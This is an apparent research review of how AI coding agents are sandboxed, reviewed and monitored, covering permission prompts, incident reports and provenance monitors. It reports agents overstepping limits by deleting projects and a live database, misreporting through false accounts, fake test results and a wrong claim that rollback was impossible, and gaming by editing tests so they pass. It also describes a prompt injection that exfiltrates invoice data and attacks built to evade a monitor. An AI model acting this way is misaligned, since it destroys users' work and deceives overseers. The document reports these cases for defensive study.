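If a system can reliably undo an action, the probability of harm matters much less. Suppose the worst result of moving a folder is that someone spends $20 worth of time restoring it. The expected harm is $0.02 if the chance of a mistake is 1 in 1,000 and $0.20 if it is 1 in 100. For the original $10,000 action, the same tenfold error in estimating that chance changes the expected harm of running it freely from $10 to $100.

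Reversibility is also easier to test than whether the user wanted the action. A team can delete a file, restore it and compare the two versions, and the result will usually apply to the next file. Whether the user wanted the file deleted has to be checked each time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists five properties that should determine how far to automate an action, including how severe the harm would be and whether an attacker could influence the action's inputs. It treats reversibility as the most important because reversibility "converts an error into a cost".

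Some common rules make an agent ask about every action it is unsure of, even one that is easy to undo. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, gives a textbook rule under which an agent should escalate if its chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if it costs more than a set budget. The cost model suggests running uncertain but reversible actions within limits and keeping reviewers for irreversible or expensive ones. This could remove many requests, since only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible.

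Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes of action, each with a suggested policy.

| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Nothing has changed | Act |
| R1: restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify someone |
| R2: compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
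| R3: hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4: irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without authorisation |

Limited reach can move an action into a safer class. For example, overwriting a file may be irreversible, but an organisation can treat it as restorable if the system first saves a copy and confirms that the save worked. If the copy fails, the overwrite stays in its original class. A backup cannot change the class of an action that discloses information to outsiders.

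Reversibility can be hard to judge. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents use. When Sufi rated 148 of them with help from an AI, only 75 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more cautious. Some of the disagreement was about which effects to count, such as whether a change that also notifies other people can still be fully undone.

Many tools publish hints about whether they only read data or might destroy it. For 118 of the 481 tools that Waghmare and Sufi could compare, the hints put the tool in a different class than the draft label did. In 20 cases, an agent that relied on the hints could have acted without the approval that the label required. Neither the hints nor the labels are certain to be right, but a team that relies on the hints alone may wrongly assume that an action can be undone.

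Undoing an action can also cause harm. In eight tests, someone else edited a file after the agent had changed it, and restoring the saved copy erased that person's work every time. A method that merged the two sets of changes kept the later edits when they were in a different paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. An action that is easy to reverse at first may therefore become hard to reverse later.

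Sorting actions by reversibility doesn't by itself reduce the number of reviews. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 2,158 agent runs. In the 29 attacks where they could identify the harmful action, their system would have required approval every time, compared with 18 times for a simple rule that requires approval before every write. But across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simple rule. Saving a copy before changing a file removed only one of those requests, because very few of the recorded actions qualified. To reduce reviews, an organisation has to build ways to contain or undo the actions its agents perform most often.

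### PegasusAI Studio's policy

PegasusAI Studio, the scientific computing platform, sorts actions mainly by what they can affect. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only answers questions and proposes changes. At "approve", the default, it can do some things on its own but must ask before doing others. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation.

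| Action at the default level | Does the agent have to ask? |
|---|---|
| Reading logs, run records and documentation | No |
| Editing files in the user's workflow and data directories | No |
| Writing anywhere else in the user's home directory | Yes |
| Submitting a workflow to run | Yes, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine shell commands |

A workflow is a set of computing jobs, sometimes hundreds of them, that run on shared machines. Submitting one uses computing time that can't be recovered, whereas a bad edit to a workflow file does little damage until someone runs it. The approval prompt therefore comes at submission, when a mistake would start to waste computing time. One approval can also cover many earlier edits, so the user has fewer decisions to make, though each takes more work to judge properly.

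Studio's policy is less cautious than the AWS guidance, which lets agents read without approval but recommends one reviewer even for low-risk writes. An agent that edits a file 40 times before running it could generate 40 approval requests under the AWS guidance but would generate one in Studio. However, Studio exempts edits based on their directory, not on whether there is a tested way to undo them. An agent could overwrite the only copy of a scientist's data without asking, so the data directory would be safer with automatic snapshots.

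While Studio's agent was helping to reconstruct the first image of a black hole, two runs failed because required software packages were missing. The agent found the cause, rebuilt the packages with the user's approval and resubmitted the workflow. All 55 jobs then succeeded, less than an hour after the first failure. This case shows that an approval step needn't make such work slow when the user is present, but it didn't test the policy with a long queue or an absent user. Most of Studio's users so far have also been its developers and their collaborators.

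Thareja and colleagues haven't moved any type of action to autopilot. They want evidence that the agent can resubmit a repaired workflow reliably and without correction before they let it do so by itself. To collect it, Studio records each failed run, whether the user asked the agent for help and how the next run ended. It then prompts the user to report whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. They had no responses to analyse when they wrote the paper.

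## How many reviews does limiting reach remove, and what does it cost?

Two companies report that their agents stop for a person less often in a sandbox, 40% less at one company and 84% less at the other. A test of YoloFS, which stages an agent's file changes, found a reduction of a little over half. These figures count different things, and none includes the review that often follows at the end of a task. The people who review agents' code at that stage are already struggling to keep up.

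### What the 84% figure counts

In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. Without the sandbox, Claude Code needed permission for every edit and nearly every command.

Anthropic hasn't said how many people or prompts the figure covers, how long the comparison ran, or whether the same people worked both with and without the sandbox. If employees who turned it on were doing different work, that could account for part of the 84% reduction. They may also have configured it better than a new user would. The figure is reasonable evidence that a sandbox can remove most prompts for some teams, but another team might not get the same result.

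The reduction also depends on how often the agent asked for approval before. Cursor, which makes a competing programming tool, reported in February 2026 that its sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Different starting points may explain some of the gap. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Cursor lets its agent edit files without asking by default, so a sandbox has fewer prompts to remove. Claude Code users who have already written broad allow-rules would likewise see only a small drop in prompts, although the sandbox would still make them safer.

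Neither company reports how much time people saved. In the experiment with four prompt designs, reviewers who saw a short description took about 16 seconds to decide. At that speed, removing 84 of 100 prompts would save about 22 minutes. People who approve by reflex spend less time on each prompt, so they would save less time and lose less protection.

### What OpenAI's 10,000 actions show

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) breaks down 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. An automated reviewer judged the agent's boundary requests.

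| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| The action ran inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| The automated reviewer approved a boundary request | 713 |
| The reviewer denied the request and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| The reviewer denied the request and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

OpenAI says that Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often with this automated reviewer than with manual approval. The sandbox doesn't account for any of that reduction, because it was on in both cases. All 720 boundary requests would have interrupted the user under manual approval, but only 3 did with the automated reviewer, which is 240 times fewer.

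The sandbox's own contribution is harder to work out. It's tempting to conclude that it removed 93% of reviews, since 9,280 of the 10,000 actions ran inside it. But many of those were probably harmless reads and searches that Codex could have run without asking anyway. If a fraction x of the sandboxed actions would otherwise have needed approval, the sandbox removed this share of the approvals:

9,280x / (9,280x + 720).

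The result is 39% if x is 5%, 84% if x is 40%, and 93% only if every sandboxed action would have needed approval. OpenAI doesn't report x. It also calls the breakdown illustrative and says the ratios depend on the work, the environment and the user's sandbox setup.

The number of remaining requests is more useful for planning. With only a sandbox, ten agents that each propose 60 actions an hour would make about 43 boundary requests an hour at this rate. One person who can review 60 an hour could keep up. In the M/M/1 queue model, each request would wait an average of about three and a half minutes for a decision. With the automated reviewer as well, a request would reach a person about once every five and a half hours.

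A person reviewing 43 requests an hour would still be at high risk of approval fatigue. The automated reviewer approved 99% of the boundary requests, and Trębacz and colleagues describe many such requests as ordinary network calls or simple Python scripts. If the approvals were right, nearly everything the sandbox stopped was legitimate work.

### YoloFS on 112 routine tasks

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* measured interruptions under more controlled conditions. The researchers gave agents 112 small tasks, each with one file operation, such as reading, moving or searching. Some files were inside the project, some were outside it, and some were reached through symbolic links, which are shortcuts from one location to another. A program simulated the user, allowing every request and choosing "don't ask again" whenever it could, so each distinct prompt counted only once.

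| System | Interactions per task, files in the project | Interactions per task, files outside it | Interactions per task, all tasks | Tasks completed | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 99% | 1.1 |
| Claude Code | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 98% | 1.0 |
| Codex | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 100% | 1.8 |
| Copilot | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96% | 1.1 |
| Gemini | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 75% | 2.9 |

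YoloFS cut Claude Code's interactions with the user by more than half without making it less successful. Most of the reduction came from work inside the project, where YoloFS needed no approval prompts because the user could still reject the changes later. Outside the project, prompts were almost as frequent as with Claude Code alone. The reduction would therefore be larger than average for a developer whose agent stays in one project, and smaller for someone whose agent works across the computer.

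Codex needed just as few interactions with an ordinary sandbox, so the test gives no reason to prefer staging for reducing prompts. The researchers told every agent to use shell commands so that the systems would be comparable. In normal use, agents do some of this work with built-in tools that have different permission rules, so the number of prompts would differ.

Single-operation tasks also don't show how one good rule could prevent many later prompts in a long session. YoloFS attaches the user's answer to a file or folder, whereas Codex attaches it to the command. When the researchers asked Codex to replace one word in a file outside the project, it wrote a small script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched for the result. It then offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, which would have let it edit any file the same way. A rule for the exact script would have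 been safe but useless, because Codex was unlikely to write that script again. YoloFS may therefore save more prompts over a full day than in this test, but the researchers didn't measure that.

The YoloFS count also excludes the final review before the user commits the changes. Adding one review to each of these small tasks would raise it from 0.4 to 1.4 interactions, more than Claude Code's 0.9. In a longer session at the same rates, with one review at the end, YoloFS would require fewer interactions after more than two operations (0.4n + 1 against 0.9n). But reviewing 200 staged changes takes far more effort than answering one prompt, so counting interactions understates the user's effort in any system that leaves review until the end.

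### Blocked work, retries and setup

Tight limits can make an agent interrupt users more often and complete fewer tasks. Gemini interrupted the user most often in the test and still failed a quarter of the tasks, in most cases because its built-in rules blocked access to files outside the project. It completed 92% of the tasks inside the project but only 55% of those outside it.

Real users run into the same problem. A sandbox that didn't fit the work contributed to 41 of the 290 reports of file misuse that the same researchers studied. Some sandboxes blocked tests, software builds or access to the graphics processor, while others allowed damage to files within their limits. The researchers also found that repeated offers to rerun blocked commands without the sandbox push users to turn it off, so a sandbox that is slightly too strict can give less protection than a looser one.

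Even when the agent succeeds, it may have to do the work twice. Codex averaged 1.8 tool calls per task, compared with 1.1 for Claude Code with YoloFS. Codex tried each command inside the sandbox, ran into the limit, asked the user and then ran the command again. For files outside the project, it averaged 2.1 calls.

An extra call to move a file takes a few seconds. Much more time is lost if a software build runs for ten minutes before the sandbox blocks a download it needs. A command that fails halfway may also have finished part of its work, such as adding rows to a table, and running it again could add the same rows twice. If an agent can tell in advance that a command needs the network, it should ask before starting it.

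A denial doesn't always waste much work. Codex found another way to proceed after 4 of the 7 denials in OpenAI's breakdown, and Trębacz and colleagues say it does so in more than half of cases. They tell the agent why each action was denied, which helps it choose a safer method. They also stop the session after repeated denials, in case the agent is trying to get around the reviewer.

Setting the limits also takes time. Anthropic's documentation recommends starting with a restrictive sandbox, monitoring which actions it blocks, and keeping separate configurations for different environments. Prompts will therefore be most common in the first days, and a company that measures the reduction after months of adjustment will report a larger one than a new user would see. At 16 seconds a prompt, a user has to avoid about 900 prompts to recover four hours of setup. A developer whose agent asks for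 approval dozens of times per request would recover that time within days, but someone who uses an agent twice a month might never recover it.

Stronger isolation can also interfere with other security measures. Companies often install software on employees' computers to detect signs of an attack. When Anthropic put its office agent, Cowork, in a virtual machine, that software could no longer monitor what the agent was doing. Administrators can export Cowork's logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

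### When review moves to the end

Programmers usually submit finished work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that somebody else reviews before they become part of the project. If a team already reviews every pull request, asking the developer to approve each of the agent's edits partly duplicates that work, and removing those prompts adds no new review. If nobody would otherwise have looked at the finished work, staging it adds a review.

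When an agent stops less often, it produces more for people to review. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a practitioner who went from committing a few hundred lines of code a week to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting agents. Reading 15,000 lines at one line a second takes more than four hours, not counting time to think about them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. These figures imply that the number of pull requests no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

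Reviewers handled the extra load mostly by approving pull requests without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers may have read some of the extra pull requests carefully before silently approving them, but probably not all. The company kept up with the volume by bypassing human reviewers, and the share of pull requests reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

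Developers elsewhere describe similar pressure. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who could compare, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding began, and 22% said it had become easier. Oversized pull requests had become more common according to 60% and less common according to 13%. Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted had become more frequent for 47% and less frequent for 19%. Only 9% of the people invited took part, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

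Reviewers also seem to be paying less attention to each line of code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests to open-source AI projects on GitHub and found that human reviewers' comments per 1,000 changed lines had fallen by about half since early 2024. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since cleaner code needs fewer of them and automated tools may now point out small faults. The rate also fell for pull requests with no sign of AI, so the decline isn't simply a reaction to AI-written code.

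Often one person benefits from fewer prompts and another does the later review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. They didn't object to AI-written pull requests as such, but they wanted a limited scope, a reason for the change, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. Without these, the reviewer has to do work that the agent's user skipped. The paper also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code needed 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code.

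Making review easier can lead people to do more of it. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub's AI code reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and 14% more comments on each. Users who see fewer prompts might similarly start running more agents, which would bring back some of the reviews that limiting reach had removed.

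A backlog of finished work is less disruptive than a backlog of prompts, because the agents can keep working. But they may build on changes that nobody has accepted. Newman and colleagues interviewed a developer whose team had several open pull requests that depended on one another, so nobody could tell what merging one would do. If a reviewer rejects the first change, the team may have to redo all the work that relied on it.

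### Do people review a batch better than single actions?

Reviewing actions together gives people context that a single prompt lacks. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers approved fewer unsafe requests when they could also see the user's restriction and the agent's earlier steps. They still decided on one request at a time, though, and half of the requests were unsafe. Someone reviewing 200 changes at once has all the context but must find the one that matters.

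People miss errors when they check finished work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants reviewed completed runs of an agent that operates a computer. When they were given a long list of steps and summaries, they overlooked small errors that had large effects. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully affect their accuracy.

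A better layout can help people follow what an agent did. Participants in *From Review to Reuse* (2026) who saw a finished task as a workflow recalled 94% of the agent's major steps on average, significantly more than those who read a chat log. But people can remember every step without noticing that one was wrong.

Medium-sized batches may be a good compromise. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents on tasks of 8 to 16 steps, such as filling a shopping cart. Each person checked some tasks only at the end and others at a few points along the way. Intermediate checks reduced the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, and each check took 38% less time because it covered fewer steps. Four in five participants preferred the intermediate checks.

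The benefit of intermediate checks depended on when the agent went wrong. They cut the time taken by about 29% when the error came early, because the agent had less to redo. They cut it by about 2% when the error came in the middle and increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Zhou and colleagues measured time rather than the share of harmful actions people caught, and nearly every task contained an error, so participants knew to look for one.

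A simplified version of their reasoning shows how large a batch should be. Suppose a check takes c seconds, redoing a step takes s seconds, and a fraction q of steps go wrong. If errors are rare and the reviewer finds all of them, the number of steps between checks that wastes the least time is about

k = √(2c / qs).

If a check takes 30 seconds, each step takes 10 seconds and errors occur once in 100 steps, the user should check about every 24 steps. If errors become ten times rarer, the best interval roughly triples, to 77 steps, so the time between checks should grow more slowly than the agent's reliability. The formula covers only wasted time, so it doesn't apply to an action that could leak a secret before the first check.

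None of these studies compared reviewers who saw harmful actions one at a time with reviewers who saw the same actions in a batch, so it is unclear which method catches more of them. The answer probably depends on whether reviewers can test the result or only read about it.

Ferris and Bonilla studied a case in which a woman with no formal training in software engineering used agents to build and run a healthcare practice's software. She couldn't usefully approve each command or read all the code, so testing the result was the only realistic option. She tried each new feature on a private copy of the system and then decided whether to release it. The agents had no access to patients' real data.

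This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she intended, but less well for things that happened out of sight. Monitors reported on backup steps without establishing that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without warning, and another report left missing checks out of its pass rate. She could have tried every page of the staged system without finding any of these faults.

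## What harm can an agent still do within its limits?

An agent that stays within its limits can still ruin the files it is allowed to edit, disclose the information it can read, and bother the people it can contact. Some of this harm is easy to repair, but some is permanent. The best evidence on the outcomes of such cases comes from the 290 public reports of file misuse in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

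### What the 290 reports can show

The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) came from GitHub's issue trackers, where users report faults in software. The others came from social media, product forums, blog posts and a public database of security flaws. Claude Code accounted for 97 reports, Codex for 61, and 11 other products for the rest. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

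The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents with confirmed harm and 49 as exploits, in which someone had demonstrated an attack. The other 83 described weaknesses that nobody had yet shown to cause harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work. The figures below cover the 207 incidents and exploits, and each row leaves out cases where the answer was unknown.

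| Question | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Changed or overwrote files 44%, deleted files 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Did the harm reach outside the project? | Yes in 42%: system files 15%, the user's other files 14%, secrets 13% |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Could anyone recover the data? | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, only partly or not at all 40% |

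Nobody knows how many agent sessions ended without a report, so these figures can't show how often agents cause harm. They probably also overstate how much of that harm is permanent, because people are more likely to write about losing a year's work than about restoring a file in ten seconds. If users reported every permanent loss but only one in five of the repairable ones, a true permanent share of about 12% would appear as 40%.

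Leaks are probably underreported, because users can't report leaks they don't notice. The cases users never noticed came from security researchers, and most involved stolen passwords or keys. These exploits may inflate the figures, because researchers tend to publish their most striking demonstrations.

### Damage inside the project

A common sandbox lets an agent write anywhere in its project but nowhere else. If each case counts equally, this limit could have prevented at most the 29% of cases that involved system files or the user's other files. It would not have prevented the 58% where the harm stayed inside the project. Preventing the 13% that involved secrets elsewhere on the computer would have required limits on reading or network access.

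By this count, about 71% of the cases could still happen in the sandbox. The sandbox would prevent about twice the share of harm that the testers in Anthropic's trial caught (13.6%), but much less than an attentive reviewer might. The comparison is rough because the cases vary widely in severity. In a few, agents wiped a whole drive, which a sandbox would have stopped, so the sandbox may prevent a larger share of the total loss than of the cases.

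An agent can do serious damage inside a project. One agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all of the project's code. Others overwrote files that held credentials or discarded work that the user hadn't saved in Git. The discarded work accounts for some of the 17% of cases in which users recovered only part of their data.

Users can't count on the agent to tell them when it has done harm. In 68% of the cases where the researchers knew how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In another 11%, it gave a false account, such as made-up test results or recovery steps. Comparing the files directly is therefore a more reliable way to find out what changed than reading the agent's summary.

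Staging or automatic snapshots can make most of this damage reversible, provided the agent can't delete the copies. Both use storage, and someone still has to notice the damage before committing the staged changes or before the snapshots expire.

### Secrets and outside effects

Once an agent has read a file, no system can undo that. If the file held a password, the owner can replace the password, but a customer can't easily replace a home address or a medical history.

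An agent can also disclose data just by reading it. Anthropic points out that a sandbox doesn't change what Claude Code sends to the model. The user's prompts and the files Claude reads still go to Anthropic, or to another company that runs the model. If a contract forbids sharing a client's file with any other company, the user may break the contract as soon as the agent reads the file.

It is safer to keep secrets out of the agent's environment and give it separate credentials for the services it needs. Somebody then has to create, renew and cancel a second set of credentials. Some work will also fail, such as a test that needs the real payment service.

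The 290 reports cover only files, so they provide no evidence on how often agents harm outside people or services. An agent that is allowed to contact people can still send them a mistaken message. For example, an assistant that manages a calendar might invite 30 people to the wrong meeting. Deleting the meeting restores the calendar, but it also sends 30 cancellations, and some people may already have changed their plans.

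The person who sets the agent's limits often doesn't suffer these harms. The loss L in the cost model should include harm to recipients and customers, or the model will understate the losses from limited reach. An outbox can hold the invitations for a few minutes, and a cap can stop the agent from inviting 3,000 people, but both also hold up legitimate messages.

### Changes that do their damage later

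Some harmful changes look fine when the developer accepts them. In several of the 290 reports, an agent that couldn't get its code to pass a test changed the test. The developer then sees that every test has passed and may commit the work. The fault remains until a customer runs into it, and by then other code may rely on the faulty version. Staging protects the project only until the commit, so it helps here only if someone checks before then whether the agent changed the tests.

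The same problem affects settings files that take effect in a later session. Anthropic's sandbox software blocks writes to some of these files. Anthropic tells people who run all of Claude Code inside the sandbox to block writes to the others and, after an unattended run, to review whatever they left writable. That review takes up some of the time the unattended run saved.

An undo is also less useful when people discover the harm late. About one in six users in the reports didn't notice the harm immediately, and the true share is probably higher because unnoticed harm rarely produces a report. Keeping old versions for a month instead of a day gives people more time to notice. This costs almost nothing for source code, which takes up little space, but it can be expensive for a large database. Restoring a month-old version of the database would also discard a month of legitimate changes.

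### When every step is allowed but the result isn't

Several permitted actions can together produce a result the user forbade. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A note from a vendor contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the individual invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks to send the file to the auditor.

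An agent can break a user's rule with a request that looks acceptable, such as one to email a file to an auditor. The agent may send email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, but the file contains data that the user said must not be sent out. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because only the earlier steps reveal it. In a local violation, the request itself breaks the rule, for example by naming a forbidden recipient.

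The usual limits would let the file through. The invoices and the report are in folders the agent may use, the email service is on the list of allowed sites, and one message is within any reasonable cap. An agent could also commit the violation without an attacker, by attaching its working file by mistake. To catch the violation, a reviewer would have to open the file and remember the original instruction.

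### Tracking where the data came from

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that does this checking automatically. Like Cordon, it traces where information came from. It uses the log from their separate recorder to keep track of each file's ancestry, meaning the data that went into it. If the agent makes a new file z′ from sources z₁ to zₖ, the ancestry L of the new file includes the ancestry of every source:

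L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ).

In the invoice example, `report.csv` has the invoice rows in its ancestry. A file of totals would too, since the agent has to read the rows to add them up. The monitor therefore also has to consider how the agent produced the file.

Before any action with outside consequences, the monitor determines what the action would do and checks that against the user's restriction. It then returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" when its record is incomplete, so that missing evidence doesn't count as evidence of safety. The strictest version blocks both violations and unknowns.

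Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor at 120 points where an agent was about to break a restriction. It detected 107 of the violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for the other six. It did better on local violations (38 of 40) than on cumulative ones (69 of 80).

They also ran two agents on tasks that contained attacks. When every request was approved, the first agent carried out a forbidden action in 52 of 120 runs (43.3%). When the system blocked violations and unknowns, this fell to 6 of 120 (5.0%). The second agent's count fell from 58 to 7. Both agents attempted as many forbidden actions as before, so the improvement came entirely from the blocking.

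The monitor needed the data tracking to detect cumulative violations. It detected 69 of the 80 with full tracking, 48 without the links between files, and only 16 without any memory of earlier steps. It also needed the user's own restriction. When it had only general warnings about sensitive actions, it detected 30 of the 80 and raised three times as many false alerts.

The blocking slightly reduced the number of harmless tasks the agents completed. The first agent completed 100 of 120 instead of 104, and the second completed 106 instead of 110. Each check took about 24 milliseconds and needed no further language model calls.

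False alerts would matter more in everyday use, where violations are rare. In the test, the monitor held up 7 of 120 harmless actions, counting both false alerts and unknowns. At that rate, if one checked action in a thousand is a violation, it would hold up about 62 harmless actions for each violation it stops. Many of those harmless actions would probably end up in the review queue. But ordinary actions may be easier to clear than the test cases, because Hossain and colleagues matched each harmless case to an attack.

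The results also depend on complete records. When the recorder missed some events, the monitor detected 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and blocking unknowns reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 77%. Attacks designed with the monitor in mind lowered detection to 60 of 80. The agents used small models with 8 billion parameters, and the attacks came from only 24 templates. A more capable agent in a real company could therefore produce chains of steps that the test didn't include.

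A human reviewer may also miss what the monitor misses. In an 80-person study by the same researchers, reviewers approved 7 of the 30 requests whose danger depended on several linked steps, whether they saw the full log or the statement of consequences.

### How limits wear away

Limits tend to loosen over time because tight limits get in people's way every day, and people rarely notice the harm from loose ones. The 290 reports include the case of a Cursor user who turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The user needed to allow only one clean-up, but the setting removed the protection from everything, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

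Policies that didn't fit the task contributed to 130 of the reports. Some allowed too much, and others blocked necessary work. When a limit often blocks legitimate work, users ask for exceptions, and the quickest exception is usually a permanent one. As these exceptions accumulate, the agent's permissions widen, which Wang and colleagues call scope creep.

Suppose a developer gives an agent two permanent permissions a week. After a year the agent has 104, including many for projects that ended months ago. If each permission expired after four weeks, the agent would have about eight at any time, plus any that the developer had renewed. Keeping one permission for a year would require 12 renewals, or about three minutes at 16 seconds each. Keeping 20 would take about an hour, and the developer may renew them all without much thought.

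Limits that exist only as instructions can disappear without anyone removing them. In 56 of the 290 reports, the agent hadn't followed a user's instruction. In 28 of these, the harness had dropped the instruction from the text the model was working from when it shortened the record of a long session, so a more obedient model wouldn't have helped.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Replit's programming agent deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community that Jason Lemkin founded for software businesses. By SaaStr's account, the database held 1,206 records of executives and nearly as many company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the software, and told the agent about it eleven times in capital letters.

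Wang and colleagues use the case to show how serious scope creep can be, and blame a sandbox that gave the agent write access to live data during development. The first-hand accounts support their claim about write access. SaaStr says it hadn't realised that the version under development and the live app shared a database. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent in development had deleted production data and wrote that this "should never be possible".

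The limit was missing from the start, and neither account describes permissions that gradually widened the agent's access. Expiring permissions therefore wouldn't have prevented the deletion, but a separate database would have. The code freeze was only an instruction, and SaaStr says Replit offered no way to enforce it.

The agent also made recovery harder by telling Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin later found that the rollback worked. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation already described the feature, so a user could have found more accurate information there than from the agent.

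The loss was therefore reversible, but Replit's rollback discarded every change made after the chosen checkpoint, including changes to the database. An app with active customers could lose the orders placed since then.

Replit now gives each published app a separate live database that the agent can't modify. The agent can usually still view live data through a read-only copy. This setup protects the data from deletion but not from disclosure, and the customer pays for a second database.

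An agent can also cause harm that appears only when the user publishes a new version of the app. At that point, Replit applies the agent's structural changes in the development database to the live one. If the agent removed a column during development, publishing also removes it from the live database, along with the customer data in it. Replit flags changes that could delete data, lets the user test them on a temporary copy and waits for approval. If the agent renamed a column, Replit drops its data unless the user confirms that it is a rename. The approval step is useful because it comes just before live data would be lost, but it still relies on somebody reading the warning.

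Separate databases are an enforced limit, unlike the code freeze, but enforced limits can also fail. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

### Matching remedies to weaknesses

Each of these weaknesses can be at least partly fixed, but most fixes bring back some of the waiting or reviewing that limited reach was meant to avoid.

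| Weakness | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can ruin the project it is allowed to edit | Stage its changes, or keep snapshots it can't delete | Storage, and a review before the commit |
| The agent can disclose any secret it reads | Keep secrets outside its environment and give it separate credentials | More credentials to manage; some tasks fail |
| A permitted message can still be wrong | Hold messages briefly and cap how many go out | Slower communication |
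| Many small permitted actions add up | Set a budget for the whole session | Large legitimate jobs stop partway |
| Permitted steps combine into a forbidden result | Track where data came from and check before it leaves | False alerts, and tools that record everything they do |
| A change causes harm after the user accepts it | Test it on a copy of the live system; keep old versions for longer | Time, storage and sometimes downtime |
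| Permanent permissions accumulate | Make them expire | More prompts |
| Tight limits lead users to turn protection off | Allow an exception for one folder and one task | Somebody has to define each exception |
| An instruction is the only limit | Enforce it through credentials or separate systems | Setup and running costs |

Just as a daily budget can limit refunds, a session-wide budget can limit how much data an agent reads. Without one, an agent that may read 50 customer records per request can read all 10,000 in the company's database with 200 requests. A budget of 500 records would stop it after ten requests. That budget would also stop a month-end report that needs every record, so someone has to approve a larger budget for that job or run it separately. If people start many sessions a day, the company needs a daily budget as well.

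Expiring permissions need similar care, because the extra prompts could lead users to turn protection off again. One compromise is to cancel only the permissions that the agent hasn't used for a month. This would remove permissions for finished projects while keeping the ones a developer needs every day. But it would also keep any broad permission that the agent uses daily, such as permission to run any Python script. A narrower rule would be better in that case, even though the developer may have to answer a few more prompts at first.

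## Can automated reviewers handle the requests that remain?

Automated reviewers catch most actions that are plainly dangerous, without the fatigue that human reviewers develop as requests pile up. They do much worse when the danger depends on what the user meant or on what a command does once it runs. In an independent test with deliberately ambiguous requests, Claude Code's reviewer stopped fewer than one in five of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

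### How Claude Code and Codex judge an action

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether to block an action. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, Claude Code first applies any rules the user has written. It ignores the broadest allow-rules, such as one for every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review. Claude can read files and make most edits inside the project without review. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and web requests.

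The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, gives a yes-or-no result. If it flags the action, the model evaluates the action again with step-by-step reasoning. Claude Code blocks the action only if the second stage also flags it.

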